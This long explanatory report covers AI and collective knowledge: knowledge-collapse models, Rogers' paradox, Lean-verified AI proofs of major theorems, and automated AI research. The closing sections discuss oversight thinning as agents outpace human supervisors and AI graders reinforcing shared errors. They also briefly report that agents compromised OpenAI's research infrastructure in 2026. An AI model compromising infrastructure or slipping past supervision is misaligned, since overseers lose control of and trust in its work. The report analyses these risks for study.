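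Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose limiting the accuracy of AI's personal advice. If general knowledge has already fallen below the tipping point, a regulator would first suspend such advice so that people have to learn for themselves again. Once general knowledge had recovered, the regulator would allow the advice but permanently cap its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run.

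They are more confident about improving the way people share what they learn, which always helps in the model. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT research centre that published the paper, likewise recommends larger and better-connected communities. In these communities people pool new findings from their own work, whereas the global aggregator pools opinions that people have partly copied from one another and from the AI. This difference can reconcile the recommendation with the case for local aggregators, which comes from another paper that Daron Acemoglu and Asuman Ozdaglar also worked on. A large community can share a great deal without treating copied opinions as new findings if it keeps track of who found out what.

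### Grandmothers and other missing people

Some evidence fits the first step of the argument. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites, and questions that ChatGPT can already answer may have added little to public knowledge.

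Kallel and El Louadi's most important criticism of the model is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. An elasticity above 4 would be very high. Doctors and lawyers must pass exams, can be sued and care about their reputations, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because a machine gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that professional standards make collapse less likely. Effort may be much more elastic where nobody checks it, as when people decide whether to look into a news story.

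Researchers could estimate the response by comparing companies that adopt AI at different times. Kallel and El Louadi suggest counting both public contributions and the people who stop contributing altogether. They expect AI's advice to get worse in any field that has passed the tipping point, and would count it as evidence against the theory if it didn't. That test suits their version of the model better than the original, in which the AI's accuracy stays fixed while people's decisions get worse.

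Other models are also short of measurements. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human skill, data quality and AI capability in three equations. All three can grow together, level off or get stuck at a low level, depending mainly on how much people rely on AI. The researchers chose numbers to illustrate each outcome, so the results can't show which is likely.

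The proposed cap on accuracy has practical problems too. A company that made its own AI less accurate would lose customers, like the insurer that kept its human reviewers. Governments would have to agree on what accuracy means and check it across borders. A cap would also give some patients worse advice today for the sake of people in the future. Having AI help people share what they learn would be more attractive. For example, the agent that fixes the engineer's fault could also draft a public explanation for her to check and post.

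In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same kind of learner, who lives for one period and works only for a private reward. Real communities also include older people whose main contribution is passing on what they know. Robbins borrows the idea from anthropologists, who think that human lives became long partly because grandmothers helped feed and raise children. Senior doctors and engineers can play a similar role by teaching and correcting what AI produces. Their work doesn't stop when AI makes learning less rewarding for the young, so it keeps the stock of knowledge above zero.

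This is a gap in the model, but experienced people can protect knowledge only as long as some of them remain. Today's senior engineers became experts by fixing thousands of faults themselves. If their juniors leave that work to AI, the next generation may have nobody with that experience, and the steady contribution that Robbins describes would shrink after a few decades.

### AI that makes discoveries of its own

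The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this its most vulnerable assumption and point to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes and has given biologists much new public knowledge. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

Acemoglu and colleagues address this in an extension on synthetic data, meaning data that AI generates without relying on human work. They add a fixed amount of new information to E in every period, so the stock can never fall to zero, even if people contribute nothing. In the example with a stock of 1, if people stop learning altogether and AI supplies a tenth of the information they used to produce, the stock levels off at 0.4. It stays at 1 if AI supplies as much as people did, and rises to about 1.37 if AI supplies three times as much.

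In this version of the model, better personal advice still reduces human effort, which lowers the stock of general knowledge if AI keeps making discoveries at the same rate. But the progress that improves AI's advice is likely to improve its research too. If discoveries increase quickly enough, general knowledge will grow even as people do less, and nothing in the model implies a collapse.

Acemoglu and colleagues think synthetic data can add real knowledge where a machine can check the result, as in games, the search for faster algorithms and formal proof. Where checking is slow or expensive, AI's output is more likely to repeat what AI has already produced. No amount of text about water pipes would have revealed how much lead was coming out of LeeAnne Walters's tap. An automatic sensor could have measured it, but somebody would have had to install one and make sure it worked.

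The model also doesn't distinguish between knowledge that people understand and knowledge that only machines can use. If AI did all the research, the stock of knowledge could be large and the advice excellent while hardly anyone could tell whether the research was sound. That would still be a knowledge collapse in the sense that matters for delegating judgement, because people in the community would have stopped doing the learning that sustains its knowledge.

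### Somebody has to keep looking

AI systems that learn mainly from one another have a related problem called model collapse. When developers train a language model on text from an earlier model and repeat this for several generations, the models gradually lose knowledge, starting with whatever is rare.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) demonstrates this with a very simple language model and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. When each generation learned only from its predecessor's text, the training text kept a fifth of its original rare words after twelve generations. When 30% of each generation's training text came directly from the book, it kept three quarters. Keeping all the earlier text as well prevented the loss completely, so developers can largely avoid this problem by keeping good archives.

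An archive can't help when the facts change. Le also invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and moved 40% of them between one generation of a small language model and the next. Even with 30% fresh text, the models gave an out-of-date city for 8% of the people if each generation started from the same original model, and for 21% if each built on the one before. With only fresh text, the figure was at most 3%. Similarly, an AI that had learned only from text written before 25 April 2014 would have given Detroit as the source of Flint's water after this was no longer true, even though it was repeating its sources accurately.

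The anthropologist Alan Rogers noticed in 1988 that copying causes the same trouble among people. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, so it spreads. As it does, fewer people notice when the world changes, and the copiers have less worth copying. In Rogers' model, the population ends up no better off than if nobody had copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

Le applies it to AI. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, finding it out for oneself takes effort worth 0.3, and 5% of facts change between one AI model and the next. People who investigate are always right and gain 0.7. Asking the AI takes no effort, so people prefer to ask as long as it is right more than 70% of the time. But the more people ask, the less new material they write, and the less accurate the next AI is. This continues until the AI is right exactly 70% of the time, when people on average gain no more than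 they did before it existed.

At that point, about 12% of people still have to investigate if people write all the text that AI learns from, and about 25% if AI writes half of it. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) got a similar result by simulating a population in which an AI copies the average of what everybody does. The AI in both models only copies, so an AI that made its own observations could do some of the investigating in people's place.

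The paradox is less severe if some people find investigation harder than others do. When Le let the difficulty vary from person to person, those who found it hard gained from the AI, and the average gain rose from 0.70 to 0.84.

People can also escape the paradox by checking the AI's answers. If they ask the AI, test its answer, and investigate for themselves only when the answer fails, the average gain rises to about 0.93, assuming each test reduces their gain by 0.05. It stays there because nobody can do better by switching to another strategy. What these people write is also correct, so the next AI learns from good text. Le has not tried this with real users, and in this example it works only if checking reduces the gain by less than 0.21, compared with 0.3 for investigating. A Flint resident checking an AI's claim about the tap water would have needed a laboratory test, which was also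 the only way to find out without the AI.

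## Mathematics as a test case for handing over the verdict

Mathematicians can hand over more of the verdict than most people can, because checking an AI's proof takes only a computer, whereas checking its claim about something like tap water takes a laboratory. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is far too long for anyone to read. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, said it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

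### How a proof used to win acceptance

In principle, a proof settles a question for good. Each step follows from earlier steps or from axioms, the starting assumptions of mathematics, so anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the conclusion. In practice, mathematicians constantly skip steps that their audience already knows to be true, as Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* explains, and readers have to trust that somebody could fill them in.

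In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis described what happens after a mathematician writes a proof. The mathematician explains it to colleagues, who look for holes, and then presents it at seminars. Referees read it for a journal. If it survives, other mathematicians restate it, generalise it and use it in their own proofs, and after enough of this they believe the theorem. De Millo and his colleagues were arguing against a plan to prove computer programs correct with very long formal proofs. They thought nobody would read such a proof or describe it to a friend, so nobody would have much reason to believe it.

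This social process can be very good at finding mistakes. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Wiles took about a year to repair it, with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

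In *Mathematics and AI*, Alper (2025) quotes a warning from the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky that people hardly ever check a hard argument in detail if they trust its author and it looks like arguments known to be correct. Voevodsky had learned this from experience. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument that a theorem by Voevodsky and a co-author could not be true, but Voevodsky later said he had kept believing the theorem until 2013.

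In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. His example was the four-colour theorem, according to which any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through well over a thousand cases. Thurston thought the proof caused controversy because people wanted to know why the theorem was true and couldn't learn that from a long list of cases. He thought doubt about the theorem had little to do with it.

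### The proof that twelve referees could not certify

In 1611 Johannes Kepler guessed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with roughly 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who worked on it for four years. They reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to try. The journal published the proof in 2005.

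Hales then set out to have a computer check everything, the text as well as the calculations, and finished with a large team in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof took about 20 years of human work and runs to about 500,000 lines. De Millo and colleagues were right that hardly anyone would read such a proof. Yet it removed the doubt that the referees had left, because mathematicians now had to trust one short program that checks proofs of any kind instead of three gigabytes of specially written programs.

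Formal proofs used to take 20 work-years per theorem, too long for them to replace refereeing. AI has made them faster to produce by translating ordinary proofs into formal ones. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### What goes into Lean and what comes out

Someone who wanted to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even would supply three things:

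1. **A definition.** A number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k.
2. **A statement.** For all whole numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even.
3. **A proof.** Since a = 2k and b = 2m, a + b = 2(k + m), so k + m is the whole number that the definition asks for.

A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and from the definitions and theorems it has already accepted. If the proof gave k × m in place of k + m, the kernel would reject it, because 2k + 2m does not generally equal 2km. It ignores who wrote the proof and how well it reads. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, stress that only the kernel needs to be trustworthy. The steps can come from any person or AI, however unreliable.

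The kernel is software too, and Lean's has had a serious bug that could let a false proof through. Programmers have therefore written several independent versions. Slides from Lean (2026) list kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself. The same mistake is unlikely to occur in all of them, just as a fault in the tests of Flint's water would not have affected the tests of its children's blood. News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma* reports that Alpöge's proof passed Lean's own kernel and independent ones.

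### Making sure it is the right theorem

Checking a proof with any number of kernels cannot show whether the statement means what its author intended. According to the Lean reference manual, acceptance is meaningful only to someone who believes that the formal statement matches the informal one and trusts the libraries it uses.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains the problem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog. He wrote two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but use natural numbers where they should use positive whole numbers. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip is fairly harmless, because Lean would never accept a proof of the false statement.

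A slip that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote that the equation has no solutions when n is greater than 2 and less than 3. No whole number lies between 2 and 3, so the statement is true whatever the equation is, and Lean would accept a very short proof. Lean would then have verified the wrong theorem, a risk that *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns students about.

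People can check that the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem says what it should by reading a line or two. Its definitions come from Mathlib, a library that more than 700 people have built and that others use every day, so a faulty definition would probably cause trouble somewhere. A separate program confirmed that the statement Claude proved was the same as Mathlib's. Nobody has to read the proof itself, which is 13 million lines long. The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis, which has a standard statement in Mathlib and a proof of about 17 million lines.

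The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check in this way. Simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. In the classification, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The project's leaders announced in the early 1980s that it was finished, but one part was missing until 2004, when two mathematicians supplied it in more than a thousand pages.

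In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, which announced a version of the theorem's proof that Lean accepts. Axiom's AI system produced the proof. Buzzard notes on the Xena blog that the file stating the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code that AI also generated.

Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups, so the definitions come from Tau Ceti. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that the theorem's meaning depends on, and has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. If Tau Ceti had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would have rejected any proof. But this argument covers only mistakes that leave a group out. If a definition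 were loose enough to include groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove, and somebody would have to find the mistake by reading the definition.

### Seven hundred papers in a day

OpenAI took a less careful approach on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 papers on 372 problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The next day it withdrew three papers because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

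About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is to be expected, since Lean's kernel catches mistakes like a plus sign in place of a minus. Even when a paper includes code, a reader has to check what the code proves. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but someone who saw "includes Lean code" on the list could easily have assumed it did.

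Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of those without a Lean check contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

A result can also be proved while its explanation remains unchecked. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids, as a paper with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues then showed that the code and the paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But anyone who reads the paper to learn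 why the result is true is reading an argument that Lean never checked.

In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes the announcement, which says that OpenAI had finished formalising the proof ten days earlier. But OpenAI showed the 1,147 pages only to a committee of five physicists. The group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on its releases called for immediate publication. Until other people can run the code, they have to take OpenAI's word for the result, which Lean was supposed to make unnecessary.

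### What mathematicians gain and lose

Mathematicians have welcomed having less checking to do. Buzzard told Anthropic that automatic formalisation will root out errors in published work and reduce referees' workload. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses automatic formalisation on his own papers and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model. Buzzard, who introduces the post, says he would not have believed it in 2024.

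Lean also lets strangers work together. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a manager who sets out the structure of a project while people around the world fill in the holes. The manager doesn't need to know whether a contributor is a professor or a teenager, because Lean will reject a bad contribution.

The complaints are mostly about understanding. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work, with theorems and proofs as its residue. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's papers AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. A Lean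 check doesn't settle who deserves credit either. Scientific American reports that an earlier OpenAI paper presented an argument two mathematicians had published in 2016 as its own.

Whether this is a serious loss depends on what people want from mathematics. Hales values its reliability "in support of science and civilization". An engineer who uses a theorem to design a code for sending data only needs the theorem to be true, but a mathematician who hopes to prove a new theorem usually needs the ideas behind earlier ones.

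Thurston had seen results arrive faster than people could absorb them. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, that mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". Within a few years most people had left, although plenty of interesting questions remained. Thurston partly blamed himself for writing proofs that few others could learn from. His work affected one field, whereas OpenAI's papers covered dozens of subjects in a day. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found just going through the list of summaries overwhelming.

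Some of this loss is avoidable. Axiom has placed machine-checked proofs in refereed journals, and mathematicians write an explanation for each one, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). An AI can also help explain a proof. But somebody has to want the explanation, and Alpöge's announcement of the Riemann proof suggests that people may want it less. He felt he had lost "a principal guiding light" (quoted in Willison, 2026), though he also called the result a dawn for all of science.

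### A check that does not depend on the author

Finding the whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 is tedious by hand. But if a stranger says they are 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms it, whether or not the stranger is honest. Lean, a proof checker, extends this to arguments millions of steps long. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding it, anyone can repeat the check, and the result is the same whether the proof came from a Fields medallist or a chatbot that was guessing.

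Checking a proof by computer isn't always easy. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen it run, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. This meant he was relying on Anthropic's hardware to check its own work. But the code is public, so a university with a large enough computer can repeat the test without Anthropic's help.

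The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority. He believes such theorems, but says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself. He is right about most people, who will never run Lean and couldn't judge a definition. In Hardwig's terms, though, the chain of trust now ends in a test that outsiders can repeat and doesn't pass through the AI or its owner, which is much better than having to trust the proof's author.

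Nothing similar exists for most public disputes. Suppose a video posted an hour ago seems to show soldiers firing on a crowd. Lean could confirm that if the video was filmed in a certain city on a certain day, and only one army had troops there at the time, then the soldiers belonged to that army. People would still argue about whether the video was genuine and where and when it was filmed. A formal proof makes a conclusion only as certain as its premises, and in a dispute like this people disagree about the premises.

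Disputes about written rules fall somewhere in between. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that researchers in France have used formal methods to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A benefit is an institutional fact, and the law that creates it can be encoded in a computer much as a definition can, but whether a particular family has reported its income honestly can't be encoded that way.

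In Lean, a proof that cites a nonexistent theorem fails immediately, and no editor has to decide what to do about it. Medicine has a few easy checks, but people often fail to use them. Anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists, yet about one in 277 biomedical papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one that didn't, according to an audit described in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The audit found invented references in 28 clinical trial studies and 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments. Publishers had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the papers it flagged, none because of the references, R&D World reports.

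Finding out whether a treatment works requires far more resources, including patients and often years of work. Readers of a trial also have to trust that the researchers recorded their data properly. In the well-known study in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories, for example, the researchers later found inconsistencies in their own data, and *Science* attached a formal expression of concern to the paper. They say that a new analysis supports the original findings. Readers can rerun the analysis if the data are public, but they can't observe the 2024 conversations to check that the data were recorded properly.

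## AI that improves AI with fewer people involved

Companies that build AI have no test for a new model's judgement comparable to Lean, which can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it. They have to judge from experiments and experience whether the new model weighs evidence better than the last one, and they increasingly use AI to run the experiments as well as to write the code. As this recursive self-improvement goes further, people will more often trust one model mainly because another model rated it well.

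### From Good's machine to a research intern

The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would then have to rely on the machine to tell them how to control it, and they would be badly placed to check whether its answer was true.

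Good started from a machine that already surpassed everyone, but AI can speed up AI research long before that. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined recursive self-improvement broadly, as AI accelerating the development of future AI, and by that definition it has begun. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, uses "full" recursive self-improvement more narrowly, for a process run entirely by machines with no human oversight, and thinks developers should obviously avoid it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, takes the same view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan complains that people use the term for anything from automated tinkering to replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas go into AI.

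In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki describes the aim as "a whole research lab in a data center", with people still setting the goals. He expects a handful of people to do work that once needed a huge organisation, and worries about how much power that would give them.

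### Once round the loop

Suppose a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes about historical dates. A researcher proposes adding old newspapers to the training text. Someone writes code to select and clean the newspapers, then trains one small model with them and one without, watching both runs for faults. Someone tests the two models and compares the results. Finally, someone decides whether to use the newspapers to train the next large model, which will help with the next round of research.

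AI agents do some of these jobs much better than others. The table shows OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents succeeded without help. Some of the estimates are taken from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communicating findings and decisions | 69% |
| Analysing results | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
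| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

People have kept more of the first and last steps. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead in coming up with ideas for much longer. People also decide which results to pursue and whether to release a model. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote.

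A person's role at each step can vary widely. With a human in the loop, a training run can't start until somebody approves it. A supervisor lets the agent start the run and interrupts if something looks wrong. Sometimes nobody is watching, or the work moves too fast for anyone to step in.

Much of the work at OpenAI could now be described as supervision. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. By October, agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days for each researcher every calendar day. A researcher who spent eight hours every day just checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it, which is too little time to approve every step.

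Supervisors can still stop work on particular AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. When it restricted Astra further in August, the computing power used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall, so research slowed little overall.

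### Whether each step comes sooner than the last

Two effects determine how fast the loop can run. Each improvement gives researchers better AI to work with, but they tend to find the easy improvements first. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, built a simple model of both effects. "Software quality" here means how much useful AI work a company gets from the same computers. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of hardware.

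If r is 1.2, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, each time quality doubles, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the AI now does research twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 0.89 times as long (1.78 ÷ 2). If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, and progress speeds up only if r is above 1.

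Small differences in r soon have large effects. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times better.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 27 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | Just over 3 years |

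Nobody knows r well. Forethought's central estimate was about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers outcomes from progress petering out to very sharp acceleration. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, but most of their estimates for other kinds of software were above 1. All such estimates use data from years when people did the research and their computers kept improving, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from ideas.

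Some of it came from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of the largest models, r depends heavily on whether AI can keep improving the data. Some of the best data may have to come from people or from measuring the world.

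The model also can't hold forever. With r at 1.2, each doubling is shorter than the last, and an infinite number of them would fit into about four and a half years. Software on a fixed set of computers must have some limit, though it could be a long way off.

Experiments might slow progress much earlier. Suppose a research project spends 80% of its time on thinking and coding and 20% waiting for training runs. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 28% as long as before, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the project would be only five times as fast. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles disappear. But more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same machines, so this limit can also rise.

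METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested on a small scale in July 2026 whether AI can improve AI training. Volunteers have long competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1%, so at the full budget both models cost more for the same gain. Newer models may do better, and the volunteers had already made the easy improvements. But the result fits the sceptical view that agents are good at cheap, simple improvements and fall behind as the work gets harder.

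### What the companies' numbers can show

In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. By October, they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers had changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could explain part of the increase. For a similar comparison in its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, so that measurement of AI's progress relied partly on AI's judgement.

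The same data can support a much more cautious forecast. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with well-known projections of how long a task AI can complete. Many of those projections come from benchmarks that a computer can mark, and real research is messier. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the projections implied. Naam thinks the gap is widening. This is a good reason to distrust extrapolations from benchmarks, though four months is a short period to project from.

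People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks with AI in early 2025. In a later study, some of the same programmers took about 18% less time with AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4% less time. These later figures may understate how much AI helps, because the study lost some of the people and tasks that benefit most from it.

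Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls, up to 12 times. METR treated these as very weak evidence when it examined the company's research from August to October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. Most of this came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, so the company was still some way from meeting the conditions of Forethought's model.

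METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the review. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that "a naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or new bottlenecks could appear.

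A third measure is pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and the better it predicts, the lower the loss. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the model that began solving famous mathematical problems scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right next token rose from about 40% to about 47%. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

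Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation, though it looks like the start of an intelligence explosion. He says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the curve, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came too early to cause the sudden drop in 2026, but it could have hidden some of the earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was.

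Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and get scores for their attempts. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capability. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* linked an earlier acceleration to models like o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. Progress can therefore speed up because people find a powerful new technique, even if AI does little of the research.

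Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic let METR see unusually sensitive data but kept most of the evidence METR found most useful out of the public version of METR's report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the public must rely on METR's word about how quickly AI is taking over AI research. Watching finished models would not give much warning either, because progress measured this way shows up only after the new capabilities exist (METR, 2026).

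### When AI marks the answers

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever scores well, so what the model learns depends heavily on who or what does the scoring. A computer can check a sum or test whether code works, but it has no answer key for whether a summary of a political dispute is fair. Companies first paid people to judge such answers, and increasingly use another AI model because it is cheaper and can mark millions of them.

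Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about public disputes and gets 100 wrong. An older model marks the answers. It catches 80 of the mistakes and passes the other 20, perhaps because both models learned from the same official reassurances. Training then corrects the 80 mistakes and reinforces the other 20. The new model is now right 98% of the time instead of 90%, but the older model gives it a perfect score. If the new model then marks its successor's answers, it will pass the same 20 mistakes, and the scores won't reveal them.

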